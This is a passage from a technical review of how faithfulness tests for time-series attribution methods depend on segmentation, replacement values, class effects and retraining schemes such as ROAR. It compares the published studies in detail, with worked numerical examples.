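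The five datasets contain hand movements in front of a camera, gestures recorded by an accelerometer, eye movements, a weightlifting exercise, and the brightness of stars measured by the Kepler space telescope. The series are 150 to 4,767 time points long. The four classifiers are a random forest, QUANT (decision trees that use quantiles of intervals), MiniRocket (a linear model that uses the outputs of many small filters), and ResNet (a deep convolutional network).

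They graded the explanations in two ways. The first, InterpretTime, replaces growing shares of the series with noise or a mean and records the relative drop in the probability of the originally predicted class. Its two scores are the area under the curve of those drops and an F-score that is also based on the low-ranked points. The second, AUCD, is the insertion area minus the deletion area, with replacement values taken from the average series of another class. Within SHAP itself, they tried replacing missing segments with zeros and with the average training series.

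For most combinations of dataset and classifier, the scores hardly depended on how the researchers cut the series. Equal windows did at least as well as the other methods and required no computation. Papadeas and colleagues explain that the other methods usually produced similar segmentations. This weakens the result, because if eight methods cut a series in much the same way, their scores will agree whether or not good boundaries matter.

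The methods cut the star data in clearly different ways, with three of them producing a mixture of very long and very short segments. With ResNet, these three had lower F-scores than the rest when the test replaced points with random noise and SHAP used zeros, but higher F-scores when the test replaced points with the overall mean. The best way to cut the series therefore depended on the replacement value in the test. Papadeas and colleagues conclude that the number of segments matters more than the method used to cut them, but they report no experiment that varies the number.

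Kim and Park did match the number of segments. They explained forecasts from an electricity transformer with seven measured variables, replaced the highest-ranked parts of the input, and recorded how much the prediction error grew:

| Treatment of the variables | Change points | Equal windows, same number |
|---|---|---|
| Related variables grouped | 25.86 | 23.25 |
| Each variable separate | 18.15 | 20.79 |

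Higher values are better, so change points won when related variables shared a segmentation but lost when each variable had its own. This result comes from one dataset and a forecasting task, but it shows that the best way to cut the series can depend on other choices in the explanation.

Other studies also found cases where equal windows did worse. *ShapeX* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) learns short patterns that help tell the classes apart and cuts the series where it matches them. On two datasets, cutting the series into equal segments instead lowered the explanations' scores. In the TS-MULE experiments, which Schlegel and colleagues call preliminary, equal windows worked well on inputs of 24 time steps, but a method that cuts at unusual changes worked better on inputs of 72. Equal windows are still a sensible default if the tester tries more than one width.

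### Choosing segments by the model's behaviour

Tran, Zhang and colleagues, in *InteDisUX*, a method presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, reject any cut that is fixed in advance. They score points by integrated gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Divide the series into many small equal segments and add up the point scores within each.
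2. Try every possible merger of two adjacent segments.
3. For each merger, measure how much more the neighbouring segments now differ in shape. Also measure the change in a faithfulness score, which is the fall in the model's confidence in the true class when the top-ranked segment is reversed in time.
4. Accept the merger that increases the difference in shape most, as long as neither measure gets worse.
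5. Repeat until no acceptable merger remains.

The number of segments can therefore vary from one series to the next, whereas LIMESegment always produced three in Tran and colleagues' experiments. They describe their approach as the first to use information from the model to improve the segments in an explanation of a time series.

On 12 datasets, averaged over five network designs, InteDisUX had a higher faithfulness score than LIMESegment every time. The scores were 0.58 against 0.35 on spectra of coffee, for example, and 0.67 against 0.18 on heartbeats. But the algorithm uses this same faithfulness score to decide which segments to merge, so a high score at the end is partly a result of selection. The researchers also tested intermediate versions of the method, which help to separate the causes:

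| Change | Datasets on which faithfulness rose |
|---|---|
| Keep LIMESegment's cuts, but score them by integrated gradients | 11 of 12 |
| Replace those cuts with mergers based on shape alone | 6 of 12 |
| Let the faithfulness score restrict the mergers too | 12 of 12 |

The new cuts helped on only half of the 12 datasets until the algorithm chose them using the same score that was later used to evaluate them. Merging segments by shape made the explanations more stable under noise on 11 of the 12, which is a separate advantage. A fairer test of faithfulness would use one kind of replacement to choose the segments and another to evaluate them. It would also control for segment length, because a merged segment covers more points and reversing it changes more of the series.

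This evidence conflicts less with the study of eight methods than the headline results suggest. Papadeas and colleagues held the attribution method constant and found little difference between ways of cutting the series. When Tran and colleagues did the same, without using the faithfulness score, they found no consistent gain in faithfulness either.

### Long segments and short ones

Any test that replaces whole segments is biased toward long ones, because replacing a longer segment destroys more of the input, whatever it contains. Comparing each segment with random segments of the same length corrects for this. Suppose replacing a 40-point segment lowers a classifier's confidence by 0.30, and replacing a 10-point segment lowers it by 0.15. If replacing random segments lowers confidence by an average of 0.28 at 40 points and 0.03 at 10 points, the long segment lowers it by only 0.02 more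 than a random segment of its length, while the short one lowers it by 0.12 more.

The random points must form an unbroken run, since scattered points damage a series in a different way. However, an unbroken run cannot always avoid the segment being tested. In a series of 100 points, every run of 40 includes at least ten points of a segment that covers points 31 to 70. Damaging the random run then also damages part of that segment, so the comparison will understate the segment's importance.

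Length also affects the ranking. Consider two invented segments in a model whose output is a simple sum of contributions:

| Segment | Points | Average score per point | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and intense | 5 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Long and mild | 40 | 0.01 | 0.40 |

The short segment ranks first by average attribution and the long one by total attribution. Both rankings are valid, but they suit different curves. Suppose the classifier's output starts at 0.60 and reaches zero when both segments have been replaced. If the horizontal axis counts segments, replacing the long one first gives the lower, and therefore better, average height, 0.25 against 0.35. If the axis shows the share of points replaced, replacing the short one first gives the lower average height, 0.23 against 0.37. A tester who ranks by total and plots against the share of points will penalise even a perfectly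 accurate attribution.

Published methods treat segment length differently. InteDisUX adds up the point scores, and Implet also gives longer segments a bonus. Papadeas and colleagues divide by length because a segment's SHAP value φ is already a total, but their tests replace single points and so need a score for each one. Copying φ to every point of a segment with |*S*| points makes the scores add up to |*S*| × φ. In the example, the long segment's 40 points would each receive 0.40 and add up to 16, although the segment contributed only 0.40. Giving each point φ / |*S*| restores the correct total and reverses the order in which the test replaces the two segments.

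This correction improved the scores in most of their experiments, especially on the eye-movement and star data, where the segments were most uneven. It made almost no difference with equal windows, because dividing every score by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged. Huang and colleagues also divide by length, as do Kim and Park. Kim and Park also replace the same share of the input at each step for every method they compare, so no method benefits from longer segments.

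Rules that select points by a threshold have a related problem, which Schlegel and colleagues noticed in TS-MULE. All the points in a segment share one score. With twenty equal segments, the points above the 90th percentile are the top two segments, or 10% of the series. With five equal segments, the top segment makes up 20% of the series, and the 90th percentile equals its score. A rule that selects only scores above the threshold then selects nothing, and one that includes scores equal to it selects the whole segment, which is twice the intended amount.

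### What happens at the boundaries

If a boundary runs through the spike of a heartbeat, one segment contains the rise and the next contains the fall. A classifier that can recognise the spike from either half performs almost as well when the tester replaces only one of them, so both segments look unimportant. If the classifier relies on the whole spike, replacing either half destroys the pattern, so each half looks as important as the whole. The tester can check for these effects by shifting all the boundaries by half a window and running the test again. If the results change substantially, they depended on where the cuts fell.

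Replacement also creates artificial edges. Mujkanovic and colleagues warn that zeros can cause "large jumps at the edges" of a segment when the neighbouring values are far from zero. A convolutional model is especially likely to react, because many of its filters respond to differences between adjacent values. For example, a filter that subtracts each value from the next outputs only zeros on a flat stretch of 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5. If the tester sets the middle two values to zero, the filter outputs −5 at one edge and +5 at the other. A network that had learned to treat a sudden drop in force as a fault would then report a fault, whatever the original segment contained.

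Replacing twenty points in one block creates two edges, whereas replacing twenty isolated points creates forty. A test that replaces single points therefore favours attributions that scatter their high scores over those that concentrate them in a few smooth regions. GradCAM's scores vary slowly along the series, which may partly explain why replacing the points it scored highest harmed the classifier's performance so little in Arends and colleagues' ECG test.

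Huang and colleagues avoid the jumps by drawing a straight line between the values at the two ends of the segment. On heartbeat data, ShapeX's precision in locating the QRS complex was 0.840 with the straight line and 0.774 with zeros. This precision measures agreement with labels that people chose, so it is only indirect evidence of faithfulness. The straight line can also preserve a pattern the classifier relies on, such as a steady rise across the segment, because the line rises in the same way.

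## How the replacement value is chosen

A network built to take 500 values as input needs all 500, so a tester who removes a segment has to replace it with other values. The classifier treats these replacements like any other data, so they may count as evidence for the class it had predicted or for a different one. The choice of replacement can therefore determine which attribution scores best on the test.

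### What each replacement keeps

For example, a segment might have the values 1, 3, 2 in a series with a mean of 0 and a maximum of 4. The table lists the usual replacements for this segment, with invented values where the replacement depends on chance or on other data.

| Replacement | 1, 3, 2 becomes | What stays or comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0, 0, 0 | A flat line |
| Series mean | 0, 0, 0 | A flat line at the series' overall level |
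| Segment's own mean | 2, 2, 2 | The segment's level, without its shape |
| Sign flip | −1, −3, −2 | The timing and size of every movement, upside down |
| Inversion around the maximum | 3, 1, 2 | The same, with a shift upwards |
| Reversal | 2, 3, 1 | Every value, in the opposite order |
| Random noise | −0.8, 1.3, 0.2 | A normal range of values, with a new roughness |
| Extreme constant | −6, −6, −6 | A level that real data never reach |
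| Stretch from another series | 0.5, 0.1, −0.4 | A realistic shape, with the other series' evidence |
| Centre of a distant cluster | −0.9, −1.0, −0.8 | The typical shape of a different group |
| Generated infill | 1.2, 2.7, 2.1 | Whatever the surrounding values suggest |

Several of these replacements remove less information than they seem to. Replacing a segment with its own mean preserves its level, so a classifier that only needs to know whether the force was low during compression loses no information it needs. The problem is worst with the segmentation method of Solís-Martín and colleagues that makes every segment as flat as possible. If the series 0, 0, 4, 4, 4, 4 is cut after the second value, replacing either segment with its own mean changes nothing. Reversing a segment leaves a symmetrical peak intact and cannot affect a classifier that uses only the segment's average or spread.

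Other replacements add prominent new features to the series. In a series with one tall spike, inversion around the maximum raises the quiet stretches to the height of the spike. This may be why inversion lowered accuracy so much when applied at random points in the 2019 experiments of Schlegel and colleagues. Noise makes a smooth signal jagged, and a convolutional network's filters may respond to the jaggedness.

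The tester can avoid impossible values by copying the same time points from another series, or from the average series of another class, as Papadeas and colleagues did for one of their scores. In a variant, the tester groups the training series into clusters by shape and copies from the centre of a cluster far from the series under test. The new segment then looks clearly different from the original, but it is smoother than a real recording because averaging cancels the noise. With any copied segment, the fall in the classifier's confidence reflects both the loss of the original segment and the evidence in its replacement.

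A generative model can instead fill the gap with values that suit the surroundings, but it may put back the feature that was removed. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a photograph of a husky that a classifier recognises by the snow behind it. A faithful attribution marks the snow. When the tester removes the snow, the generative model fills the gap with more snow because the rest of the scene is snowy. The prediction doesn't change, so the correct attribution fails the test. The same problem would arise with heartbeats, since a model filling a gap between irregular beats would probably generate another irregular beat.

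Some explanation methods learn their replacements. The comparisons in *Class-Specific Explainability for Deep Time Series Classifiers* (2022) include a method that learns how to replace each time step, and another that smooths the series and adds Gaussian noise. Learned replacements can work well inside an explainer, but a test has to treat every attribution alike, so it should not use a replacement tuned to one of them.

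The word "mean" can refer to the mean of the whole series, of the segment, or, in some studies, of the last few values before each point. Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2024), in *Improving the Evaluation and Actionability of Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification*, use "local mean" for the average of all test series at the same time point. These values can be far apart, so when a paper reports "mean replacement", readers need to know which mean was used.

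### Why zero is not empty

Whether zero means "nothing" depends on how the engineers prepared the data. Most public benchmark series are standardised by subtracting each series' mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so zero is the series mean. Solís-Martín and colleagues standardise each sensor over the whole dataset, so zero is that sensor's average reading. If a worn engine runs hotter than average, setting its temperature to zero makes the engine look healthier.

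In a force curve measured in newtons, zero means that the press met no resistance, so it is not a neutral replacement value. Neither is the series mean. A crimp curve is low at both ends and high during compression, so its mean is well below the normal compression force, and inserting it into the compression phase makes the crimp look as if strands were missing. The average of all training curves at each time point would fit better, but if 96% of the parts are sound, that average is nearly a sound curve, and replacing a faulty segment with it would remove the fault from the curve.

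A flat line is suspicious whatever its value, because real sensor readings fluctuate. In an electrocardiogram it can mean a loose electrode or a stopped heart, and in a factory it can mean a stuck sensor. A classifier trained to detect faults may have learned to treat flat lines as a sign of one.

One check that takes little compute is to give the classifier a series made entirely of replacement values and look at the class probabilities. If the replacement carries no evidence, no class should be much more probable than the others. When Picard and colleagues did this with images, the model assigned a high probability to one class for most of the replacements they tried.

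### Sixteen replacements on the same networks

Schlegel and Keim (2023), in *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI*, showed how much the choice of replacement value matters. They tried 16 replacements with seven attribution methods on small convolutional networks. Nine of the replacements changed single points, and the other seven changed segments a tenth of the series long. Two of the three datasets, FordA and FordB, contain 500-point sensor recordings that are either normal or anomalous. The third, ElectricDevices, has 96 points per series and seven classes.

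For each series, Schlegel and Keim lowered a threshold from the 99th percentile of the attribution to the 25th, replaced the points whose attribution was above it, and recorded whether the predicted class changed. They used the training data, on which the networks were 94% to 99% accurate, because they were looking for shortcuts the networks had learned.

On FordA, when single points were replaced with zeros, occlusion changed 2,029 of 3,601 predictions and no other method changed more than 1,746. When whole stretches were replaced with an extreme low constant, plain gradients (saliency) changed the most predictions (2,088), followed by KernelSHAP (2,049), and occlusion changed the fewest (1,639). The networks and the attributions were the same in both cases.

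Results on the other datasets also varied with the replacement method. On ElectricDevices, when zeros replaced single points, DeepLIFT changed the most predictions, 8,782 of 8,926, compared with 7,227 for saliency. When an extreme low constant replaced single points, saliency changed more than DeepLIFT, 8,261 to 7,955. On FordB, KernelSHAP changed 1,777 of 3,636 predictions when zeros replaced single points and 3,472 when zeros replaced stretches. Schlegel and Keim advise against relying on a single replacement. They also compare the extreme low constant to an adversarial attack, because the class changed only after they had altered many values.

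Some of the sixteen replacements were duplicates. Zero and the "local mean" gave identical counts for all 21 combinations of dataset and method, both for single points and for stretches. This must happen if the local mean is the mean of the whole standardised series, which is zero. The paper describes the version for stretches as a "subsequence mean", but if it had used each stretch's own mean, identical counts in all 21 cases would be very unlikely.

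Of the 112 combinations of replacement and method on FordA, 61 changed between 1,743 and 1,746 predictions. Methods that disagree about which points are important would not be expected to agree so closely on this number. A plausible explanation, which the paper does not give for FordA, is that all the predictions for one class changed while those for the other stayed the same. The smaller class makes up 48.7% of the FordA training data, or about 1,754 series. On FordB, the recurring count is 1,777, and the smaller class has about 1,774 series. The networks misclassified about 1% of the training series, or up to about 36, which is more than enough to explain the differences between these counts and the class sizes.

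If this is right, the common count gives almost no information about the attributions. By the 25th percentile, the test has replaced three quarters of the points, and a random ranking would probably have flipped the same class. Schlegel and Keim suspected something similar on FordB, where they thought the network had learned a range of values for one class and assigned everything else to the other. The 3,472 changes there show that the second class could also flip under some replacements. Counting the changes separately for each class would settle the matter.

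### When the replacement resembles a class

*Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* examines how the effect of a replacement value depends on the class. Baer and colleagues had noticed that in Schlegel and Keim's results, a large share of the series often kept their predicted class whatever the replacement. Their explanation is that a classifier can learn to associate certain values with a class. If the classifier associates zeros with class A, replacing segments of a class A series with zeros leaves the prediction intact or even strengthens it, however good the attribution is.

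Suppose a crimp classifier treats flat stretches as a sign of a fault. It assigns a faulty curve a 0.95 probability of being faulty, and this barely changes whether the tester replaces the most relevant or the least relevant segments first. The two probability curves coincide, so the degradation score is zero for any ranking. On sound curves, the same attribution method might score 0.40. The average score is then 0.20 if half the test curves are sound and 0.36 if 90% are, even though the classifier and the attributions are the same. This is a class-dependent effect, in which the test responds strongly to inputs of one class and weakly to inputs of another.

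Baer and colleagues subtract a penalty for such differences. If D̄S is the mean degradation score over all series and D̄S*ᵢ* the mean for class *i*, the adjusted score is

DS*c* = D̄S − *α* × Δ, where Δ = (1/(*C*(*C* − 1))) × Σ |D̄S*ᵢ* − D̄S*ⱼ*|.

Here *C* is the number of classes, the sum runs over all pairs of classes, and *α*, which is between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty. With two classes, Δ is half the difference between their scores. If both classes have equally many series and *α* is 1, the adjusted score is the lower of the two class scores, because the average of two numbers minus half their difference is the smaller number.

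They tested two convolutional networks, ResNet and InceptionTime, on FordA, FordB, ElectricDevices and Wafer, a two-class dataset from semiconductor manufacturing. The five attribution methods were occlusion, plain gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and GradientSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from gradients. They drew 300 test series per class and replaced 2% of the points at a time, up to half the series. These are the scores for occlusion on InceptionTime with zeros, and with Gaussian noise that has the same mean and standard deviation as the series:

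| Dataset | Zeros | Zeros, after penalty | Noise | Noise, after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | 0.205 | −0.001 | 0.141 | 0.002 |
| FordB | 0.103 | 0.015 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Wafer | 0.278 | 0.016 | −0.204 | −0.419 |
| ElectricDevices | 0.269 | 0.162 | −0.036 | −0.091 |

On FordA, replacing segments with zeros gives a score of 0.205, the average of about 0.41 for one class and almost 0 for the other. The replacements that scored highest before the penalty, usually zeros and the mean of the preceding values, also tended to show the largest differences between classes. On Wafer, occlusion was the best of the five methods with zeros and the worst with noise, where GradientSHAP scored highest at 0.177.

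The overall score also depends on the mix of classes, which sampling each class equally had hidden. When segments were replaced with zeros, the two Wafer classes scored about 0.54 and 0.02. One class makes up 89% of the full test set, so a tester who used the full set would report roughly 0.48 if that class is the one that scored 0.54, and 0.07 if it is the other.

Baer and colleagues also tried nine constants from −2 to 2. For occlusion on InceptionTime, the adjusted score on Wafer was 0.056 with the constant 1 and −0.337 with −1. On FordB, the highest score was 0.039, with the constant 0.5, and the score fell to −0.076 with −1. Negative constants gave negative adjusted scores in most cases, so the attributions seemed to rank the points backwards for at least one class. No constant was best everywhere, and on FordA none of the nine raised the adjusted score of occlusion on InceptionTime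 above 0.002.

When there are many classes, the penalty can be small even if one class doesn't respond at all. For example, if six of seven equally common classes score 0.40 and the seventh scores zero, the mean is 0.343 and the penalty is only 0.057. Baer and colleagues give a similar warning about ElectricDevices.

A difference between classes can also reflect how the model works. For example, a classifier might label a heartbeat recording normal unless it finds an irregular beat. In a normal recording, no segment matters more than another, and replacing any of them with a bland value leaves the label unchanged. The correct score for that class is therefore zero, but the penalty would count it against the attribution. Baer and colleagues also recommend reporting a separate score for each class, which lets a reader consider both possible causes of the difference.

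### Each replacement has its own right answer

Picard and colleagues show that the dependence on the replacement extends beyond neural networks. A linear model outputs *b* + Σ *wᵢxᵢ*, where *xᵢ* is an input value and *wᵢ* its weight. Replacing *xᵢ* with zero lowers the output by *wᵢxᵢ*, so replacing inputs in descending order of *wᵢxᵢ* gives the best possible deletion curve. For this model, occlusion, integrated gradients, the gradient multiplied by the input, and RISE (which averages the model's output over random masks) all rank the inputs in that order, so all four are optimal.

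Picard and colleagues' second replacement adds random noise between 0 and 1 to the input. The noise averages ½, so the expected output changes by *wᵢ*/2 whatever *xᵢ* was, and the optimal order depends only on the weights. They conclude that plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which both return the weights, are optimal in this case. Their proof seems to have the direction wrong, because positive noise on an input with a positive weight raises the output. Taking the weights in rising order gives the lowest curve, so a ranking in falling order would do worst. The main point still holds, because a ranking that is optimal for replacement with zeros is generally not optimal for added noise.

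The same reasoning works for any replacement value *r*. Putting *r* in place of *xᵢ* lowers the output by *wᵢ*(*xᵢ* − *r*), so the correct ranking depends on *r*. Suppose segment A has the value 2 and a weight of 1, and segment B has the value 0.5 and a weight of 3:

| Replacement value | Fall from replacing A | Fall from replacing B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| −1 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 1 | −1.5 |

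A matters more than B when the replacement value is zero, but B matters more than A when it is −1. When it is 1, replacing B raises the output. None of these results is wrong, because an attribution always measures importance relative to some reference, and changing the replacement value changes the reference used in the test. If two replacement values give conflicting results for an attribution, the tester therefore can't conclude that one of the results is wrong.

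Real networks show the same instability. Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet trained to recognise photographs, and the methods' ranking by deletion score changed greatly with the replacement value. Their ranking by insertion score was steadier, though most of the images scored in the insertion test are unlike anything in the training data.

An earlier study proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, which is roughly the same as the degradation score, and reported that this made rankings more consistent. Picard and colleagues tested the combined score with ten replacements and twelve methods and found it about as unstable as the scores it combines. They suggest that the earlier study had tried only replacements that remove little information. Comparing both orders of replacement is still useful for the reasons that Šimić and colleagues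 give, but the choice of replacement can still distort the results.

### When the explainer and the test share a value

Occlusion, LIME and SHAP all replace parts of the input to compute their scores, so each has an advantage when the test uses the same replacement value as the method.

Schlegel and Keim's results on FordA fit this pattern. Captum, the software library they used, fills occluded points with zeros by default. They tested nine replacements for single points. Occlusion came first with three of them (zero, the series mean and the dataset mean), which are all practically zero after standardisation. It came last with each of the other six.

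Solís-Martín and colleagues offer a more direct comparison, because they ran LIME and SHAP with several replacements inside the explainer. Higher selectivity is better:

| Replacement inside the explainer | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.835 | 0.800 |
| One | 0.728 | 0.692 |
| Normal noise | 0.582 | 0.581 |
| Uniform noise | 0.560 | 0.581 |
| Segment's own mean | 0.573 | 0.582 |

GradCAM, which needs no replacement value, scored 0.741. LIME and SHAP both beat it when they used zeros but fell far behind when they used means or noise, so GradCAM's rank against them depends on the replacement value.

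The paper doesn't make clear which value the test itself used for LIME and SHAP. It defines selectivity as removing inputs "by setting it to zero for example", and states that the remaining methods used zeros. If the test always used zeros, the explainers that also used zeros had an advantage because their replacement value matched the test's. If the test copied each explainer's own replacement, zeros may have disrupted the classifier more than means did. In either case, the gap between 0.835 and 0.573 doesn't show that zeros make LIME more faithful.

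When Solís-Martín and colleagues checked whether identical inputs received identical explanations, LIME passed every time with zeros as the replacement and almost never with the segment's mean. This is odd because identical inputs have identical segment means, so the software may have done something that the paper does not describe.

A tester can give every explainer the test's replacement value so that they all measure the effect of the same change, though plain gradients don't use a replacement value. Alternatively, the tester can use a value that no explainer used. This removes the advantage of sharing the test's value, but it can penalise an attribution that was correct for its own value, as in the example with A and B. Running both versions shows how much of an explainer's lead depends on sharing the test's value.

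### Averaging over replacements

Serramazza and colleagues began with InterpretTime, which originally replaced points with standard noise (mean 0, standard deviation 1). On artificial data with two classes, all four of their classifiers assigned every series to the negative class as the noise increased. The scores became nearly useless; for ConvTran, a transformer network, the best attribution method scored 0.463 and a random ranking scored 0.444.

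They therefore tried six replacements: standard noise, noise matched to the whole dataset, noise matched to each time point, the mean of the whole dataset, the mean at each time point, and zero. They kept only the replacements under which the attributions scored at least 15% higher than a random ranking, and averaged over those. On the artificial data, this removed all three kinds of noise. The best score for ConvTran rose to 0.619, compared with 0.433 for a random ranking, and the rankings agreed better with the known answers.

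The three remaining replacements gave almost the same scores, but this may be because they were nearly the same value. The artificial series consist largely of sine waves, whose averages are probably close to zero. If so, the agreement is weak evidence that the ranking would hold with a different replacement. Averaging scores over near-identical replacements also distorts the result. On standardised data, averaging over zero, the series mean and the dataset mean counts zero three times, which favours any explainer that uses zero.

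The rankings did not hold on recordings of people doing the military press, a weightlifting exercise. These are the scores on ConvTran with 15 segments per body-position signal, with a simple average added in the last column:

| Method | Standard noise | Noise matched to time point | Noise matched to dataset | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.871 | 0.549 | 0.674 | 0.698 |
| Feature ablation | 0.776 | 0.608 | 0.699 | 0.694 |
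| Feature permutation | 0.653 | 0.654 | 0.633 | 0.647 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.681 | 0.484 | 0.656 | 0.607 |
| Random | 0.522 | 0.289 | 0.565 | 0.459 |

A different explanation method scores highest under each kind of noise. Feature permutation shuffles a segment's values between series, while feature ablation replaces them with a fixed value. SHAP has the highest average, by 0.004, because it wins by a large margin under one kind of noise, but ablation beats it under the other two. The average depends on which replacements the tester includes, and nobody has a principled list of which to use. Serramazza and colleagues call the choice an open problem and claim only that averaging mitigates it.

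The 15% rule should also be used with caution, because it selects replacements by their results. If an attribution does no better than chance with a given replacement, either the replacement or the attribution may be at fault. Discarding such results will bias the average in favour of the attributions. A safer filter would ignore the attributions. For example, the tester could replace randomly chosen segments and reject a replacement value if nearly every altered series ends up in the same class.

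### Other remedies

Nguyen's doctoral thesis, *Robust Evaluation of Attribution Methods for Explainable Time Series Classification* (2025), presents AMEE, a framework that alters each series in several ways and measures the effect on several "referee" classifiers. AMEE then combines the results into a score called Explanation Power, which allows comparisons across methods, referees and datasets. The thesis reports high agreement with the known answers on artificial data, and with experts' explanations on selected real datasets.

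Using several referee classifiers should reduce the influence of any one classifier's odd reaction to zeros. But the referees can share a weakness, as Serramazza and colleagues' four classifiers did when noise pushed them all towards the same class. If most referees perform worse when a segment is replaced, the segment probably contains useful information about the class, but the classifier being explained may not have used it. For an operator who wants to know why a particular model rejected a crimp, that model's own result therefore matters more than the panel's.

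Picard and colleagues instead build a replacement for one specific model. They search for an image that brings the activity just before the network's final layer as close to zero as possible, so that the output depends almost entirely on that layer's fixed offsets. In their tests, this removed information more efficiently than the standard replacements and kept the images closer to the training data. The same search could in principle run on a time series, but it would not guarantee equal probabilities, since the offsets may favour one class.

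The simplest remedy is to report results for each replacement separately. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* tests faithfulness on hospital records in three ways: deleting a measurement, replacing it with that variable's median in the training data, or replacing it with the patient's nearest observed value of the same variable. The study uses the nearest value as its primary strategy because it is the most realistic. However, this can leave the input almost unchanged, because a patient whose heart rate has been high for hours will probably receive another high heart rate. The paper's method had the highest faithfulness on four of five network designs under the primary strategy, but this does not establish that it would also rank highest under the other two strategies.

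Even with separate results, small changes in rank mean little. In *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series*, the proposed method has the best deletion score on epilepsy recordings, while GradientSHAP leads on a dataset of human activities, 0.411 to 0.418. A gap of 0.007 is weak evidence, whether it separates two methods or two replacements. The reversals on FordA and Wafer are much larger.

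Baer and colleagues suggest testing each series with several replacements that push the prediction towards different classes. For crimps, this could mean replacing segments of a faulty curve with stretches from sound curves, and segments of a sound curve with stretches from faulty ones. The prediction can then change for both classes, which may not be possible with zeros. The result shows which segments the model uses to distinguish the two classes, so it suits an operator who wants to know why the model classified a part as faulty rather than sound. With more than two classes, the tester also has to choose which class to compare against, and that choice may change the ranking of the segments.

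## Unfamiliar inputs, and what retraining changes

A frozen model may fail on an altered series because the series is out of distribution, however carefully the tester chooses the replacement value, and the test will count this failure as a loss of information. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) made this objection central to the debate in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Machine learning assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution, and replacing parts of the test data alone breaks that assumption.

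"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" showed how large the effect could be on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A ResNet-50 network correctly classified 76.68% of the intact pictures. When a random 90% of the pixels in each picture were replaced with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was still in the pictures, but the original network could not use it without retraining.

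This can make a poor explanation look good. Suppose a crimp classifier relies only on the settling phase, where the force is low, and gives a curve a probability of 0.95 of being faulty. The tester replaces one phase at a time with zeros:

| Phase replaced | Probability afterwards | Cause of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Settling | 0.70 | Lost evidence |
| Rolling | 0.90 | Slightly odd curve |
| Compression | 0.50 | Very odd curve |
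| Springing back | 0.93 | Slightly odd curve |

An "explanation" that ranks the phases by height, without using the classifier, puts compression first. Replacing that phase with zeros lowers the probability to 0.50. Replacing the phase that the correct explanation ranks first lowers it only to 0.70, and replacing a random phase lowers it to 0.76 on average. The random control doesn't reveal that the height ranking is a false explanation, because zeros are more unusual in some phases than in others, and the ranking happens to pick the phase where they are most unusual.

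### Retraining on the altered data

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a classifier and compute an attribution for every input in the training set and the test set.
2. In every input, replace the highest-ranked 10% of the values with a fixed value.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training data, and measure its accuracy on the altered test data.
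4. Repeat the training five times from different random starting points and average the results.
5. Do the same with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the values replaced.

The new classifier is trained on series with replaced segments, so these inputs are no longer unfamiliar. If the attribution is good, replacing the segments it ranks as most important should remove the information the classifier needs and leave it with low accuracy.

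Hooker and colleagues compared 18 attribution methods on three sets of photographs. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that blocks negative signals) all did worse than a random ranking at every level, although they had seemed to work when the network was not retrained. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the gradients from several noisy copies of an input, did far better than random.

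Later work suggests that the shape of the removed regions explains much of this result. The two winning methods tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing pixels from photographs of birds, neither of which uses the model. When half of each picture was removed, accuracy after retraining was 71% if the missing pixels were scattered and 28% if they formed a single rectangle. When 90% was removed, accuracy was 62% and 5%, respectively.

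In the 2026 version of their paper, they also blurred the attributions before running ROAR. Blurring uses only the attribution, so it can't add information about the model, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Another way of smoothing improved the score in 74. Among unblurred attributions, the roughness of the masks alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy between methods.

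Song and colleagues also construct a minimal case in which an input has two features, each set by a coin flip, and the class equals the first. Half of the models use the first feature and the rest use the second. If an explainer correctly reports which feature each model uses, and the tester removes that feature and retrains, accuracy averages 75%. If every report is replaced with "the first feature", accuracy drops to 50%. That is a better ROAR score, although the reports no longer depend on which feature a model uses.

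These experiments used images, so the size of the bias in time series is unknown. A test that uses one fixed set of equal segments should be less affected than one that replaces single points, because it removes unbroken runs of the same length for every attribution.

### Replacements that hide the hole

Retraining also introduces a problem. Suppose the series in one class have a bump near the start and those in the other have a bump near the end. A faithful attribution marks the bump, and the tester replaces it with zeros. The retrained classifier can learn to tell the classes apart by where the zeros are. Its accuracy then stays at 100%, so the faithful attribution fails the test.

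Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, call this class information leakage. They describe it with mutual information, written *I*, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let *C* be the class, *x*′ the altered input and *M* the mask, which records the positions of the replaced values. Then

*I*(*x*′; *C*) = *I*(*x*′; *C* | *M*) + *I*(*M*; *C*) − *I*(*M*; *C* | *x*′).

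The left side largely determines how accurate a retrained classifier can be. The test is meant to measure only the first term on the right, the information in the remaining values once the mask is known. The second term is the information in the mask by itself. The last term is the information the mask would add to the altered input. If the replaced segments are plainly visible, the altered input already reveals the mask, so the last term is zero and doesn't offset the second.

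The leak can be large. Rong and colleagues trained a network on only the masks for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full photographs.

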